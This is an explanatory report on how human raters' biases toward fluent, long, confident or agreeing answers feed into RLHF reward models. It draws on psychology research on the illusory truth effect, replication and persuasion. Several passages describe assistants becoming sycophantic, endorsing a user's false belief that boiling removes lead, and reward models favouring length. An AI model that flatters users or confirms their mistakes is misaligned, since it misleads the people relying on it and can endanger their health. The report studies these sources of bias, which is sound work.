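# Fluency, Confidence and Agreement in Human Judgment as Sources of Rater Bias in AI Training

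## How human ratings train AI models, and what would make a bias stable

Companies that build AI assistants ask people to compare their models' answers, and use the comparisons to train later versions. These people, called raters, may be paid workers, volunteers or ordinary users. A rater may prefer an answer because it reads easily, sounds confident, is long or agrees with the person who asked, regardless of its accuracy. Rater bias is a systematic tendency to rate answers higher for features that do not make them better.

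Psychologists had studied all four tendencies for decades before people began rating chatbots. It is less clear how far the tendencies generalize. If people everywhere share them, regardless of how much they know or how much time they have, they are a fixed feature of human raters. If they vary with the rater's background or working conditions, AI developers can respond by changing whom they ask and how.

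### From one choice to a trained model

Suppose a user says she boils her tap water to remove lead and asks how long to boil it. A model produces two answers. One explains that boiling kills germs but leaves the lead in the water, and suggests a filter. The other recommends boiling it for ten minutes. A rater reads both and picks one. The prompt, the two answers and the rater's choice make up a preference pair.

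Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the technique of that name (RLHF) in three steps. First, developers take a model that only continues text and use examples to teach it to answer questions. They then collect preference pairs and use them to train a reward model, usually a copy of the same language model adapted to give any answer a single score. In the last step, the language model writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model takes the raters' place in this step and reproduces their mistakes. If most raters liked the ten-minute answer, the reward model may learn to give higher scores to answers that accept a user's premise, and the assistant may then accept users' premises on subjects unrelated to lead.

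Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), skip the separate reward model and train the assistant directly on the preference pairs, using the same formula for choices. Where a program can check the answer, as with computer code or a formal proof, developers can reward correctness without asking a rater. No automatic check exists for style or for preferences that are hard to quantify. Lambert treats RLHF as one part of present-day training, largely concerned with these qualities.

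### What a 60% preference teaches

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. It gives answer 1 a reward r₁ and answer 2 a reward r₂, and makes the probability of choosing answer 1 depend only on the difference:

$$P(1 \text{ over } 2) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) points out that anyone who applies the formula to human votes assumes that each vote is a noisy but unbiased measurement of a difference in quality.

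Take two answers of equal quality, one of them longer, and let raters choose the longer one 60% of the time. The correct reward gap is zero. Training looks instead for the gap d that makes the votes most probable, which means maximizing

$$0.6 \ln \sigma(d) + 0.4 \ln (1 - \sigma(d)).$$

The slope of this expression is 0.6 − σ(d), so the maximum is where σ(d) = 0.6. Solving for d gives ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The reward model therefore adds about 0.41 points for length, and later optimization can enlarge the effect. More votes of the same kind don't correct the bias, because they only make the estimate more precise.

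*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) measures rater bias using log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), where p is the rate at which raters choose an answer. It takes pairs in which one answer endorses a user's false belief and the other corrects it, and averages the log-odds of choosing the endorsing answer. If the reward model can fit the votes exactly, a positive average means that endorsing answers get a higher mean reward than corrections. The average can favor a different side than a simple count of wins. Suppose raters prefer the endorsing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs, but only 1% of the time in a tenth, where the endorsement is absurd. The endorsing answer wins nine of the ten pairs, but the average log-odds are about −0.09 because the one lopsided loss outweighs the nine narrow wins.

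Rates near 60% occur in real data. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an estimate in which an AI annotator, following a rule of preferring the longer answer, matched 57.1% of human choices on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare anonymous models, and 57.7% in PRISM, a collection of human ratings. If bias alone produced those rates, they would correspond to reward gaps of 0.29 and 0.31. Ferrara and colleagues found a stronger preference for longer answers in MultiPref, a dataset with 227 raters. When one answer had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, raters chose the longer one about 73% of the time (log-odds of 0.99). None of these figures measures bias alone, since a longer answer is sometimes the better one.

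### When a shortcut misleads

A heuristic is a judgment shortcut that uses an easily seen cue to judge a quality that is hard to check. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) expected raters to take such shortcuts, relying on surface properties more than on facts because facts take effort to verify. They had one group of online workers mark specific errors in AI answers and another group score the same answers for overall quality. Workers agreed closely on whether an answer refused the request (0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) and less closely on whether it contained a factual error (0.64). Refusals lowered the overall scores most, while factual errors lowered them much less.

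Whether a heuristic is sensible depends on cue validity, which is how well the cue tracks the quality it stands for in a given setting. In daily life, a person who answers without hesitation often does know, partly because bluffing is awkward and can damage a reputation. Suppose half of all answers are correct, and a sure tone accompanies 80% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones. A listener who believes answers given in a sure tone, without checking them, will be right about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for one who believes every answer.

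Suppose a model is trained on this listener's choices. The model can sound sure whether or not its answer is right, so training can spread that tone to every answer. If it does, a listener who still trusts the tone will be right half the time, the same as by guessing. The listener hasn't changed, but tone is no longer a valid cue because training has made it the target.

So a preference for a cue is rater bias only if it is stronger than the cue's validity in that setting justifies. Experimenters test for this by varying the cue while keeping the content the same. For the earlier question about lead, they could start with a plain answer such as "Boiling does not remove lead. Use a filter that does."

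| Cue | Change | Rewritten answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ease | Harder to read | "Ebullition effects no diminution of plumbic contamination; recourse to a filtration apparatus capable of such diminution is advisable." |
| Length | More words, no more information | "Boiling does not remove lead. You can boil the water for one minute or for twenty and the lead will still be there, because boiling is not something that removes it. What does remove it is a filter, so a filter of that kind is the thing to use." |
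| Confidence | Less sure | "I think boiling may not remove lead, though I could be wrong. Perhaps try a filter that does." |
| Agreement | Warmer toward the user | "You are right to worry about lead, and boiling is a careful habit. It does not remove lead, though, so use a filter that does." |

Psychologists use the term processing fluency for how easy it feels to read, understand or recall something. Of the four cues, agreement is the hardest to separate from accuracy. The version in the table flatters the user and keeps the facts, but agreeing with her fully would mean wrongly telling her to go on boiling. A model that does this is sycophantic, and its behavior may result partly from agreement preference, a tendency in the judge. Shapira and colleagues add that a rater might favor an agreeing answer for its supportive tone, or because the rater shares the user's mistaken belief.

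The cues are hard to separate in practice. Hosking and colleagues gave models hidden instructions to answer cautiously or authoritatively, and in simple or technical language, then asked another group of workers to rate how assertive and complex the answers were. The workers also rated answers in simple language as less assertive. The cautious instruction raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, which changed content as well as tone, so the researchers had to exclude the refusals. Benchmarks for reward models also try to separate the cues. One that *BiasReducer* (2026) uses has separate test sets for length, assertiveness and sycophancy, among others.

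### Why it matters whether raters share a bias

If one rater likes long answers and another likes short ones, their biases partly cancel, but a bias common to all raters does not. Ferrara and colleagues model each rater as acting on the true reward plus a personal bonus for some attribute, such as length. In this model, adding 0.41 to the true reward of every long answer and subtracting 0.41 from every rater's bonus for length leaves the probability of each vote unchanged. The votes can therefore be used to estimate how raters differ from one another, but not to separate a shared bias from real quality. That requires outside information, such as judgments by raters known to be unbiased.

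They also ran a simulation with 60 artificial raters who favored answers signed with certain names. On one attribute, a third of the raters had the opposite bias. The average bias was 1.13 in log-odds, but the pooled votes favored the attribute by only 0.70 because the two groups partly offset each other. A training method built to handle disagreement between groups of raters removed only 4 to 18% of the drift that ordinary DPO produced, because the groups shared most of the bias.

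A bias that all raters share would persist even if a company changed labeling vendors or moved the work to another country. It would also push separately trained models in the same direction, so comparing different companies' assistants would not reveal it. A bias confined to hurried or uninformed raters is easier to address, because hiring or better working conditions might fix it.

### Three tests

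This report applies the same three tests to each of the cases that follow. The first is whether the effect appears in cultures far from the one where it was first found, and in languages that express doubt or politeness differently. The second is whether it persists among experts. A chemist can judge the claim in the lead answers without relying on tone, so if she still prefers the more confident version, ignorance can't fully explain the preference. The third is whether the effect persists when raters get feedback on earlier choices, are paid for accuracy, or have the time and means to check. An effect can pass one test and fail another. For example, a preference might appear in every country but disappear when raters look up the facts, which would make it correctable even though it is universal across cultures.

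Such results can be compared on a common scale, the standardized effect size d. It is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread (g is a close variant with a correction for small samples). If fluent answers average 4.6 on a seven-point scale, clumsy ones average 4.0 and the standard deviation is 1.5, then d is 0.4. When both groups' scores are bell-shaped and equally spread, a d of 0.60 means that a random score from the higher group is higher than one from the lower group about 66% of the time. For a d of 0.15, the figure is 54%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

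Each of the three tests is meant to find a moderator, a condition or trait that makes an effect larger or smaller. A moderator is harder to find than an effect because finding one means comparing two differences, each with its own error. A study can easily be large enough to show that people prefer fluent answers but far too small to show whether Brazilians prefer them more strongly than Danes do.

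It is hard to tell whether a bias is stable across cultures, partly because of who took part in the studies. Joseph Henrich and colleagues argued in 2010 that psychology had drawn too heavily on people from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. Many of these participants were American undergraduates taking psychology courses, according to *Culture and Attention*. *The hierarchical framework of wellbeing (HiFWB)* puts people from WEIRD countries at about 12% of humanity, and on some measures they are outliers. For example, the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal, occurs only in some populations, according to *Agency, time, and causality*, although it was long thought to be universal.

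In *Many Labs 2*, one of the largest checks on this problem, Klein and colleagues (2018) repeated 28 published findings using procedures that other scientists had reviewed beforehand. They tested each finding in about half of 125 samples, which together included 15,305 participants from 36 countries and territories. Fifteen findings held up at the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the median effect fell from a d of 0.60 in the original studies to 0.15. Eleven effects, most of them among the largest, varied detectably from sample to sample. Results differed little between WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) samples and less WEIRD ones. Overall, results varied more between effects than between the places where researchers tested them.

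Schimmelpfennig, Spicer and colleagues (2024), in *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity*, doubt that the project could have detected much cultural variation, so its result may not justify generalizing from one country. Americans made up 39% of its participants, and every site was a university or Amazon's online labor market. On a measure of cultural distance, the average site was closer to the United States than Germany is. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues then simulated studies of the same design, with an effect of 0.35 in the United States that shrank to zero in the most culturally distant countries. The project's comparison of WEIRD with less WEIRD samples detected even this extreme pattern only 28% of the time. When the effect shrank by half instead, the comparison detected the change 4% of the time.

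A reanalysis of *Many Labs 2* that used a finer measure of culture and participants' countries of birth did not substantially change the original conclusions. But it used the same participants, and many of the 28 effects were too close to zero to vary much anywhere. *Many Labs 2* is decent evidence that students in Toronto and Amsterdam respond alike, but only weak evidence about people who have never attended university.

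## Repeated trivia statements and the feeling of truth

People find a statement easier to read the second time, and they tend to judge it truer. Psychologists call this rise in judged truth the illusory truth effect. Experimenters can easily use it to study how processing fluency affects judgment, because they can repeat a statement without changing its wording.

Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino published the first paper on the effect in 1977. Their participants judged the validity of a list of statements in each of three sessions, held two weeks apart. *That's just like, your opinion, man*, a later article on the effect, gives two examples of these statements. A true one was that in Malaysia, when a man goes to jail for drunkenness, his wife goes too. A false one was that divorce exists only in technically advanced societies. The second and third lists mixed repeated statements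 with new ones. Participants rated the repeated statements as more valid than the new ones, and their ratings of the repeated statements rose from session to session, at least as much for false statements as for true ones.

Repetition makes a statement easier to process, but a reader may also remember having seen it. Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz therefore left repetition out of an experiment published in 1999 and changed only how legible the statements were. They showed short statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colors that either stood out from the background or were hard to read against it. Participants were more likely to judge a statement true when they could read it easily.

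### Why ease might feel like truth

The usual explanation is that a reader first has to recognize a statement's words and work out what they mean together, and some of that work carries over, so the second reading takes less effort. The reader notices that the statement is easy to read but not why. In everyday life, ease can be a valid cue to truth, because a claim that fits what a person already knows is easier to take in and is more often correct. The reader therefore treats ease as a sign of truth, even when it comes only from repetition or a clear typeface.

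Christian Unkelbach tested the last of these steps in 2007. He trained participants to associate ease with falsehood, without telling them about the link, and the effect reversed. So people's trust in fluent statements depends at least partly on what they have learned about ease from experience, which is some reason to think that training or a different environment could change it.

A rival account, the referential theory, explains the effect of repetition through memory rather than a feeling. A statement about Osorno activates a reader's memories of Osorno and Chile. Reading the statement links those memories, and rereading it strengthens the link. The reader then judges the statement true because the memories fit together. Udry and Barber argued in 2023 that repetition works only if the meaning stays the same, so a second statement that names Osorno and Chile but relates them in a way inconsistent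 with the first would not seem any truer.

Each account has a result that it explains poorly. The referential theory does not readily explain Reber and Schwarz's finding, because a more legible color adds no links between memories. The fluency account can explain why meaning matters, but only if fluency includes ease of understanding as well as ease of reading. The accounts are compatible, and Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) caution in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* that their pooled results cannot distinguish between them.

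### How large the effect is

Ye and colleagues combined 366 effect sizes from 182 studies with 31,184 participants. In a typical study, participants first read or heard a set of statements (the exposure phase) and later judged the truth of those statements mixed with new ones (the test phase). The effect is the difference in rated truth between the repeated and the new statements. The average effect before correction is g = 0.57, as reported in the review's *Supplementary Information*.

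That average is probably too high. Results from small studies vary a lot by chance, so a small study usually reaches statistical significance only when its measured effect happens to be large. If researchers or journals leave out the studies that miss the threshold, the remaining small studies overstate the effect. Ye and colleagues found the pattern this would produce when they plotted each effect against its precision. The imprecise results clustered on the high side, with few of the null or negative results that chance should also have produced.

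To correct for this, they used a method called PEESE (precision-effect estimate with standard error). It fits a line through the results, giving more weight to precise ones:

$$g_i = b_0 + b_1 \, SE_i^2 + \text{error}$$

Here gᵢ is one measured effect and SEᵢ is its standard error, which is larger in smaller studies. The corrected estimate is b₀, the effect the line predicts for a study with no sampling error. If b₀ is 0.37 and b₁ is 4, the line predicts an effect of 0.53 for a small study with a standard error of 0.2, and 0.41 for a larger one with a standard error of 0.1.

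The corrected g was 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44), about a third lower than the original average. With an effect of that size, one person's average rating of repeated statements would exceed another person's average rating of new ones about 60% of the time.

The exact figure is somewhat uncertain because PEESE becomes less accurate when the true effect differs a lot between studies, as it did here. Many papers also omitted the statistics needed to calculate an effect size, so Ye and colleagues estimated the missing values from other studies. Their result ranged from 0.35 to 0.44 depending on those estimates. Henderson, Westwood and Simons (2021) report in *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect* that they gave up a planned meta-analysis because about half of the 181 studies they found gave no usable measure of how much the ratings varied.

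Henderson and colleagues also found that 96% of the studies reporting an overall test of the effect had a positive result. For comparison, they cite 44% for psychology papers that journals had accepted before anyone knew the results. It is unlikely that nearly every study of the illusory truth effect was large enough to detect it, so some null results are probably missing. The corrected interval is still well above zero, so the missing studies make the size of the effect more uncertain than its existence.

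The size of the effect also depends on the material. Ye and colleagues found a g of 0.41 for ordinary statements but 0.17 for news headlines. Experimenters usually choose trivia so obscure that participants know little that would help them judge it, but they are less selective with headlines. Readers may also be warier of anything that looks like a social media post.

### When readers learn that a statement is false

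In some experiments, a cue during the exposure phase indicated whether a statement was true or false. For instance, participants might hear all the false statements in a woman's voice, or read "it is unlikely that" before a claim. At the test phase, the statements appeared without these cues. The table shows the corrected effects from Ye and colleagues' supplement, with the number of effect sizes in parentheses. A negative value means that participants judged repeated statements less true than new ones.

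| Cue at first exposure | Statement marked as true | Statement marked as false |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase of certainty or doubt | 0.16 (7) | 0.01 (10) |
| Reliable or unreliable source | 0.64 (16) | −0.21 (16) |
| Label such as "true" or "false" | −0.60 (1) | 0.27 (5) |
| Feedback right after each judgment | 0.67 (2) | −0.58 (2) |
| Feedback after the exposure phase | 0.75 (7) | −0.90 (7) |

Without any cue that a statement was false, the effect of repetition on judged truth was 0.43. Across all cues of falsity it was −0.18, so people who learned that a statement was false later took its familiarity as a sign of falsity. Delayed feedback reversed the effect most strongly. Phrases expressing doubt reduced it to about zero, and labels did not reliably reduce it.

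The comparison between kinds of cue is weak because several categories have only a few results. The single result for labels marked "true" is compatible with almost any effect. A cue may also fail because people forget it. Someone who remembers a claim but forgets that an unreliable voice made it can judge it only by how easy it is to read the second time.

### Whether knowledge protects people

Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, found that repetition made people judge a statement as truer even when they knew the correct answer. Researchers had long assumed that repetition could sway only people who did not know it. The study included statements on facts that earlier participants had usually known, and after the experiment the researchers checked what each of their own participants knew. They called the effect knowledge neglect,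 meaning that people fail to use what they know when a statement is easy to process.

The result leaves open what happens in the reader's mind. A person might search her memory first and rely on ease only if she finds nothing. Or ease might settle the matter before she searches. Fazio and colleagues wrote each possibility as a model with three probabilities. K is the chance that a person retrieves the relevant knowledge, F the chance that ease leads her to answer "true," and G the chance that she answers "true" when she guesses. For a false statement, the probability of answering "true" is

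$$\text{Knowledge first: } (1-K)\,[F + (1-F)\,G]$$

$$\text{Fluency first: } F + (1-F)(1-K)\,G$$

If a statement is well known (K = 0.9), guesses are split evenly between "true" and "false" (G = 0.5), and repetition raises F from 0.1 to 0.3, the models predict the following shares of "true" answers.

| Statement | Model | New | Repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be false | Knowledge first | 5.5% | 6.5% |
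| Known to be false | Fluency first | 14.5% | 33.5% |
| Known to be true | Either | 95.5% | 96.5% |

Both models predict that people will almost always answer "true" to statements they know are true. The models differ on statements that people firmly know to be false. If people consult their knowledge first, repetition should hardly affect their answers to these statements, but if they rely on fluency first, it should affect them a great deal. Fazio and colleagues found that the fluency-first model fit their data better, which suggested that even well-informed people often judge a statement without searching their memory.

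Shechter and Klauer (2025), in *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect*, disputed that conclusion. They noticed that the original knowledge-first model had more unknowns than the data could determine, because a "true" answer looks the same whether it comes from ease or from a guess. They merged those two routes and added a separate boost for repetition. They also allowed K to be lower for false statements. Someone who reads that nocturnal desert animals sleep during the day finds a match in memory, but someone who reads that they sleep at night has to retrieve the same fact and then notice the conflict.

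With these changes, the two models did about equally well on seven existing data sets from six papers. A study that included children favored the fluency-first model, and one with statements at five levels of plausibility favored the knowledge-first model. The older data therefore did not settle which process comes first. One reason is that the 2015 experiments counted a falsehood as "known" if 60% of earlier participants had answered it correctly, so these falsehoods were not known very firmly.

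Shechter and Klauer then ran two experiments with 324 people in total. In the first, 198 English-speaking online workers rated how interesting 60 statements were, then judged those and 60 new ones true or false. The statements came in sets of three on the same topic: one true, one false but plausible, and one absurd. Repetition had the largest effect on true statements (d = 0.37), a smaller one on plausible falsehoods (0.25) and the smallest on absurd ones (0.17).

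Shechter and Klauer compared the models using a misfit score that grows with the distance between predicted and observed answers. The fluency-first model scored 30.0, far above the average of about 2 expected if it were correct. The knowledge-first model scored 0.5, against an expected average of about 1. One objection is that absurd statements are hard to read, so repetition may not make them much easier. To address this, Shechter and Klauer tried a fluency-first model that gave absurd statements their own level of ease and their own boost from repetition, but it still fit poorly.

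The second experiment used the same statements but varied how easily people could recall what they knew. Before each statement, 126 German-speaking students in Freiburg read a sentence that was either helpful or irrelevant. For "Helicopter is an airplane without an engine," the helpful sentence was that helicopters need fuel and gliders do not. Helpful sentences made the students much better at telling true from false, but they did not change the size of the repetition effect. The knowledge-first model again fit better, with a misfit score of 13.1 against 47.1 for the other model, but that was still well above the 2 expected of a correct model. Repetition also affected true statements more than false ones, the opposite of what both models predicted.

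The evidence favors knowledge first, though mainly because of the first experiment. Repetition can still sway people who know better, since it made even absurd statements seem slightly truer. But the evidence suggests that firmer knowledge weakens the effect. The participants were mostly students and online workers answering general-knowledge questions, so the results provide little direct evidence about professionals. A chemist who reads that boiling removes lead from water is probably more like someone judging an absurd statement than someone half remembering a fact from school.

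### Intelligence, payment and attention to accuracy

General mental ability seems to protect people less than knowledge of the subject does. De keersmaecker and colleagues compared people who differed in cognitive ability, preference for intuitive or analytic thinking, and desire for definite answers. People were prone to the effect whatever their cognitive profile, as Warren (2019) summarized in *When false claims are repeated, we start to believe they are true*. Shechter and Klauer later gave their online workers the cognitive reflection test, a set of puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. The scores were so uninformative that they dropped the test from their second experiment. Other researchers have found the effect in people from 5 to 80 years old, and in people with and without schizophrenia.

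Paying people for accurate judgments does not appear to help either. Speckmann and Unkelbach found in a 2022 study that it did not reduce the effect. Nadarevic and colleagues found in 2021 that time pressure did not enlarge the effect, which is surprising if people rely on ease of processing when they have no time to think. In the pooled studies, warning participants that some statements were false made no reliable difference, whether the warning came before the first reading or before the test. A rater who works slowly for an accuracy bonus, with instructions that warn about false claims, might therefore be no less susceptible to the effect of repetition than a hurried one.

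The task people do during the first reading matters more. Ye and colleagues found that repetition had a later effect of only 0.10, with a confidence interval that includes zero, when participants first judged whether each statement was true. The effect was 0.42 when they did an unrelated task, such as rating how interesting the statement was, and 0.47 when they read passively. Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh had shown the same contrast within a single study, where repetition later increased belief among people who had rated interest but not among those who had rated truth. Bell and colleagues also found no effect when people processed statements with accuracy in mind. Lin and colleagues reported in 2024 that prompts to consider accuracy protected professional content moderators, whose job repeatedly exposes them to false claims.

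One explanation is that judging truth makes people retrieve what they know, and this knowledge then competes with the feeling of ease. Henderson and colleagues raise the simpler possibility that people who have already rated a statement try to give a consistent answer the second time. The protection seems to fade after about two days, which may be why the 1977 experiment found an effect even though its participants judged truth in every session. Its sessions were two weeks apart.

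### Where the participants came from

All the published studies that Henderson and colleagues found came from 12 Western countries, with nearly half from the United States. The team classified studies by the location of the first author's institution, which is only a rough guide to where participants lived. More than half of the studies used students. The team found no studies by researchers in Asia, Africa or Latin America, but it searched in English and may have missed some.

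The gap has barely narrowed. Ye and colleagues, whose search ran to February 2025, counted 49 articles with studies in Europe, 47 in North America, 3 in Oceania, one in Asia, one in South America and none in Africa. They included only documents in English. The two articles from Asia and South America are far too few to estimate how the effect varies across cultures, or to establish that it is as common outside the West as within it.

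Shechter and Klauer suggest that repetition might affect belief more in collectivist societies, because hearing a claim often can mean that many people believe it, and their agreement may carry more weight there. Nobody has shown this difference. If people learn to trust ease, as Unkelbach's reversal experiment suggests, the effect could also be weaker where familiar claims are more often false, for example among people who grew up with heavy state propaganda. Or the connection between ease and truth may be so common in ordinary life that people learn it everywhere. The existing samples cannot distinguish these possibilities.

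### From trivia to AI answers

People who rate AI answers seldom see the same sentence twice, but they often see the same claim in different words, which may be enough to make it feel true. Ye and colleagues found an effect of 0.63 when the test phase used a paraphrase of the original statement, compared with 0.36 for exact repetition. The higher figure is based on only 16 effect sizes, and the difference was not statistically reliable, so the safest conclusion is that paraphrase does not seem to remove the effect.

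Repetition can bias a preference pair only if it helps one answer more than the other. Two answers from the same model often share most of their claims, and a shared claim gives a rater little reason to choose between them. The risk is greater when one answer contains a familiar misconception and the other an unfamiliar correction. Many people have heard that boiling makes water safe, but fewer have heard that it leaves lead behind, so the answer that recommends boiling may feel truer to a rater who has never thought about lead. A wish to agree with the user would favor the same answer, so a vote for it would not show which of the two influenced her.

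An answer that corrects a misconception usually has to repeat it, which risks strengthening belief in it. Ye and colleagues judge this risk smaller than researchers once feared, because corrections can work without increasing belief in the false claim. The strong reversals after feedback support this, though vaguely expressing doubt may be less effective than plainly stating that the claim is false.

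The wording of the task could also matter. Asking a rater which answer is better or more helpful resembles the unrelated tasks that did not reduce the effect, while asking her to judge the accuracy of each answer before choosing one resembles the truth judgments that nearly removed it. This step would be easy to add, but the protection fades quickly, so a rater who works on similar topics for months would probably need it every time.

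The laboratory studies also differ from AI rating in their materials and measures. Three quarters of the studies in Henderson and colleagues' map used trivia statements, which come without reasons or sources. AI answers usually give reasons, and a rater can find an error in the reasons even if she doesn't know the conclusion is wrong. The experiments measured how true a single statement seemed, while raters casting a preference vote weigh accuracy together with tone, length and usefulness. An effect of g = 0.37 on rated truth could therefore correspond to a much smaller difference in votes, particularly when the answers differ in other ways.

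Comparing answers may help raters notice false claims. In the 2015 experiments, participants sometimes missed a falsehood that they later identified on the knowledge check. Shechter and Klauer point out that the check showed the true and false versions together, so either one could bring the right fact to mind. A rater has the same advantage when one answer in a preference pair says that boiling removes lead and the other says that it doesn't, but not when both answers make the same mistake or when she scores one answer at a time. In those cases she would have to look the claim up, which would put her in much the same position as the participants who received feedback and afterwards trusted the repeated falsehoods less than new statements.

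## Long explanations and long words

Raters often choose the longer of two AI answers, although they would tend to prefer short, simple ones if they judged only by ease of reading. They must therefore like longer answers for some other reason, perhaps because people have learned to associate more text with a stronger case. A long answer can also be easy to read if it uses short words and plain sentences, so raters may prefer it for both its length and its ease.

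### Needlessly long words

Many writers expect difficult words to impress their readers. *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (Oppenheimer, 2006) surveyed 110 Stanford undergraduates, and 86% admitted to using complicated language to make an essay sound more valid or intelligent. The paper's experiments suggest that such language has the opposite effect.

In one of Oppenheimer's experiments, 71 students each read an excerpt from a personal statement for graduate study in English and decided whether to admit the applicant. Some read the original. Others read a version in which Oppenheimer had replaced a third or all of the nouns, verbs and adjectives with their longest synonyms in a thesaurus. He combined each decision with the student's confidence in it, on a scale from −7 to 7. The average was 0.67 for the original, −0.17 for the partly altered version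 and −2.1 for the fully altered one.

Mechanical substitution can produce bad prose, so the low ratings may have been deserved. Oppenheimer therefore also replaced long words in a sociology dissertation abstract with shorter ones. Students rated the author's intelligence at 4.80 out of 7 after reading the simplified version and 4.26 after reading the original (d = 0.44). Students also rated Descartes as more intelligent when they read the simpler of two published translations, even when they knew he was the author.

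Typefaces had a similar effect. Students who read an essay in an ornate italic font rated its author's intelligence at 4.04, compared with 4.50 for those who read it in Times New Roman. But the effect reversed in an experiment with only 27 students. Those whose copy was hard to read because the printer was low on toner rated the author a full point higher than those whose copy was clear. Oppenheimer suggests that they noticed the obvious cause of the difficulty, tried to allow for it and overcorrected.

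Oppenheimer's five experiments gave consistent results, but the statistical evidence from the first four is borderline. A p-value is the probability of finding a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real effect, and researchers usually require it to be below 0.05. Oppenheimer's reported statistics give p-values of about 0.09, 0.06, 0.05 and 0.10 for the main results of these four experiments when the tests don't assume a direction for the difference. The effect therefore needs larger replications.

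Oppenheimer also warns against generalizing from Stanford students, who could understand the difficult words. Experts might find technical terms easy to read and take their absence as a sign that the writer is an outsider. He cites a study in which students who used more long words had better exam grades, so vocabulary can be a valid cue to knowledge. A reader who marks writers down for every long word may sometimes penalize the better-informed one.

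### Hard-to-read type and careful thinking

Difficult text might make readers think harder. Adam Alter and colleagues reported such an effect in 2007, after giving 40 Princeton students the three puzzles of the cognitive reflection test. Students who received the puzzles in a hard-to-read font solved an average of 2.45, compared with 1.90 for those who received a normal font. If this result were reliable, a developer could make raters more critical by showing them text in a hard-to-read font.

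*Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) combined the original experiment with 16 attempts to replicate it. Among 7,367 participants, those who read the normal font solved an average of 1.43 puzzles, and those who read the difficult font solved 1.42. The 95% confidence interval for the difficult font's effect ran from 0.06 fewer correct answers to 0.05 more, which rules out anything close to the original effect. Participants with the difficult font took about 53 seconds instead of 50, but the extra time did not improve their answers.

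The original result came from one puzzle about how long machines take to make widgets, which 16 of 20 students solved in the difficult font and only 4 of 20 in the normal one. In another sample of 300 Princeton students, half solved it, so the group with the normal font had probably done unusually badly by chance. Meyer and colleagues also found no benefit among people of high ability, although Alter and two colleagues had proposed that the effect was limited to them. *Disfluent fonts do not help people to solve math and non-math problems* (Sirota, Theodoropoulou and Juanchich, 2020) again found no benefit, whatever the participants' skill with numbers.

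These replications suggest that making an answer harder to read is a poor way to get raters to check it. They do not test whether hard-to-read type makes an author seem less intelligent.

### Counting arguments and weighing them

Research on persuasion suggests why long explanations appeal to people. Chaiken (1980) distinguished systematic processing, in which people examine the arguments, from heuristic processing, in which they follow simple decision rules. Chaiken later listed a message's length and number of arguments among the cues people can use in such rules.

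In 1984, Richard Petty and John Cacioppo tested how the number of arguments in a message affects its persuasiveness. Participants read either three or nine arguments for a new graduation exam. The arguments were strong or weak, as judged in a pilot study, but about equally easy to understand. Some participants were told the exam would begin the next year, others in ten years. A Japanese summary of the experiment, *論拠の質と数は区別しよう* ("Let's distinguish the quality of arguments from their number"), reports that the number of arguments, but not their quality, swayed people when the exam was ten years away. When it was a year away, quality mattered instead, and having more arguments made a strong case more persuasive but a weak case less persuasive.

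Involvement matters because examining arguments takes effort. Students who will have to take the exam have a reason to check whether each argument is good, while those who will have graduated by then can skip that effort and assume that a position with nine arguments is probably sound. *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, 1981) had found a similar contrast with a different cue, the expertise of the source, which mattered more to people whom the issue did not affect.

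To tell a good argument from a bad one, a reader needs motivation and enough knowledge to check the argument against facts. Someone who badly wants to know whether boiling removes lead, but knows no chemistry, may still have to judge an answer by how thorough it looks. A bonus for accuracy would give a rater more reason to check answers, but not the knowledge to do so.

Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985), in *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion*, tested the role of knowledge directly. They gave 120 psychology students in Milwaukee two minutes to list facts about environmental preservation and two minutes to list things they had done about it. They divided the students into three groups by how many items they listed. One to two weeks later, each student read an interview in which a biology graduate student gave three arguments against preservation.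 The strong arguments cited sources such as the *Wall Street Journal*, and the weak ones relied on sources such as a friend's father on the board of a car company. Each argument was written in about 160 words and again in about 70 to 80, with essentially the same information.

The table shows how much further students moved toward the speaker's position, on a 15-point scale, when arguments were long instead of short and when they were strong instead of weak. The differences come from simple averages of the study's group means.

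| Items the student had listed | Effect of longer arguments | Effect of stronger arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 4 | 1.5 | −0.8 |
| 4 to 6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| More than 6 | 0.1 | 1.1 |

Length had a statistically significant effect only on the students who had listed the fewest items, and strength only on those who had listed the most. Students who knew more seemed to rely less on an argument's length and more on its strength, but the study was too small to establish that length affected the groups differently. The direct test of that difference was not significant (p < 0.17), and each combination of knowledge, length and strength had only 8 to 14 students. The measure of knowledge also included personal actions, and a pilot study had found that people who listed more items cared more about the issue, so some of the apparent benefit of knowledge may come from involvement.

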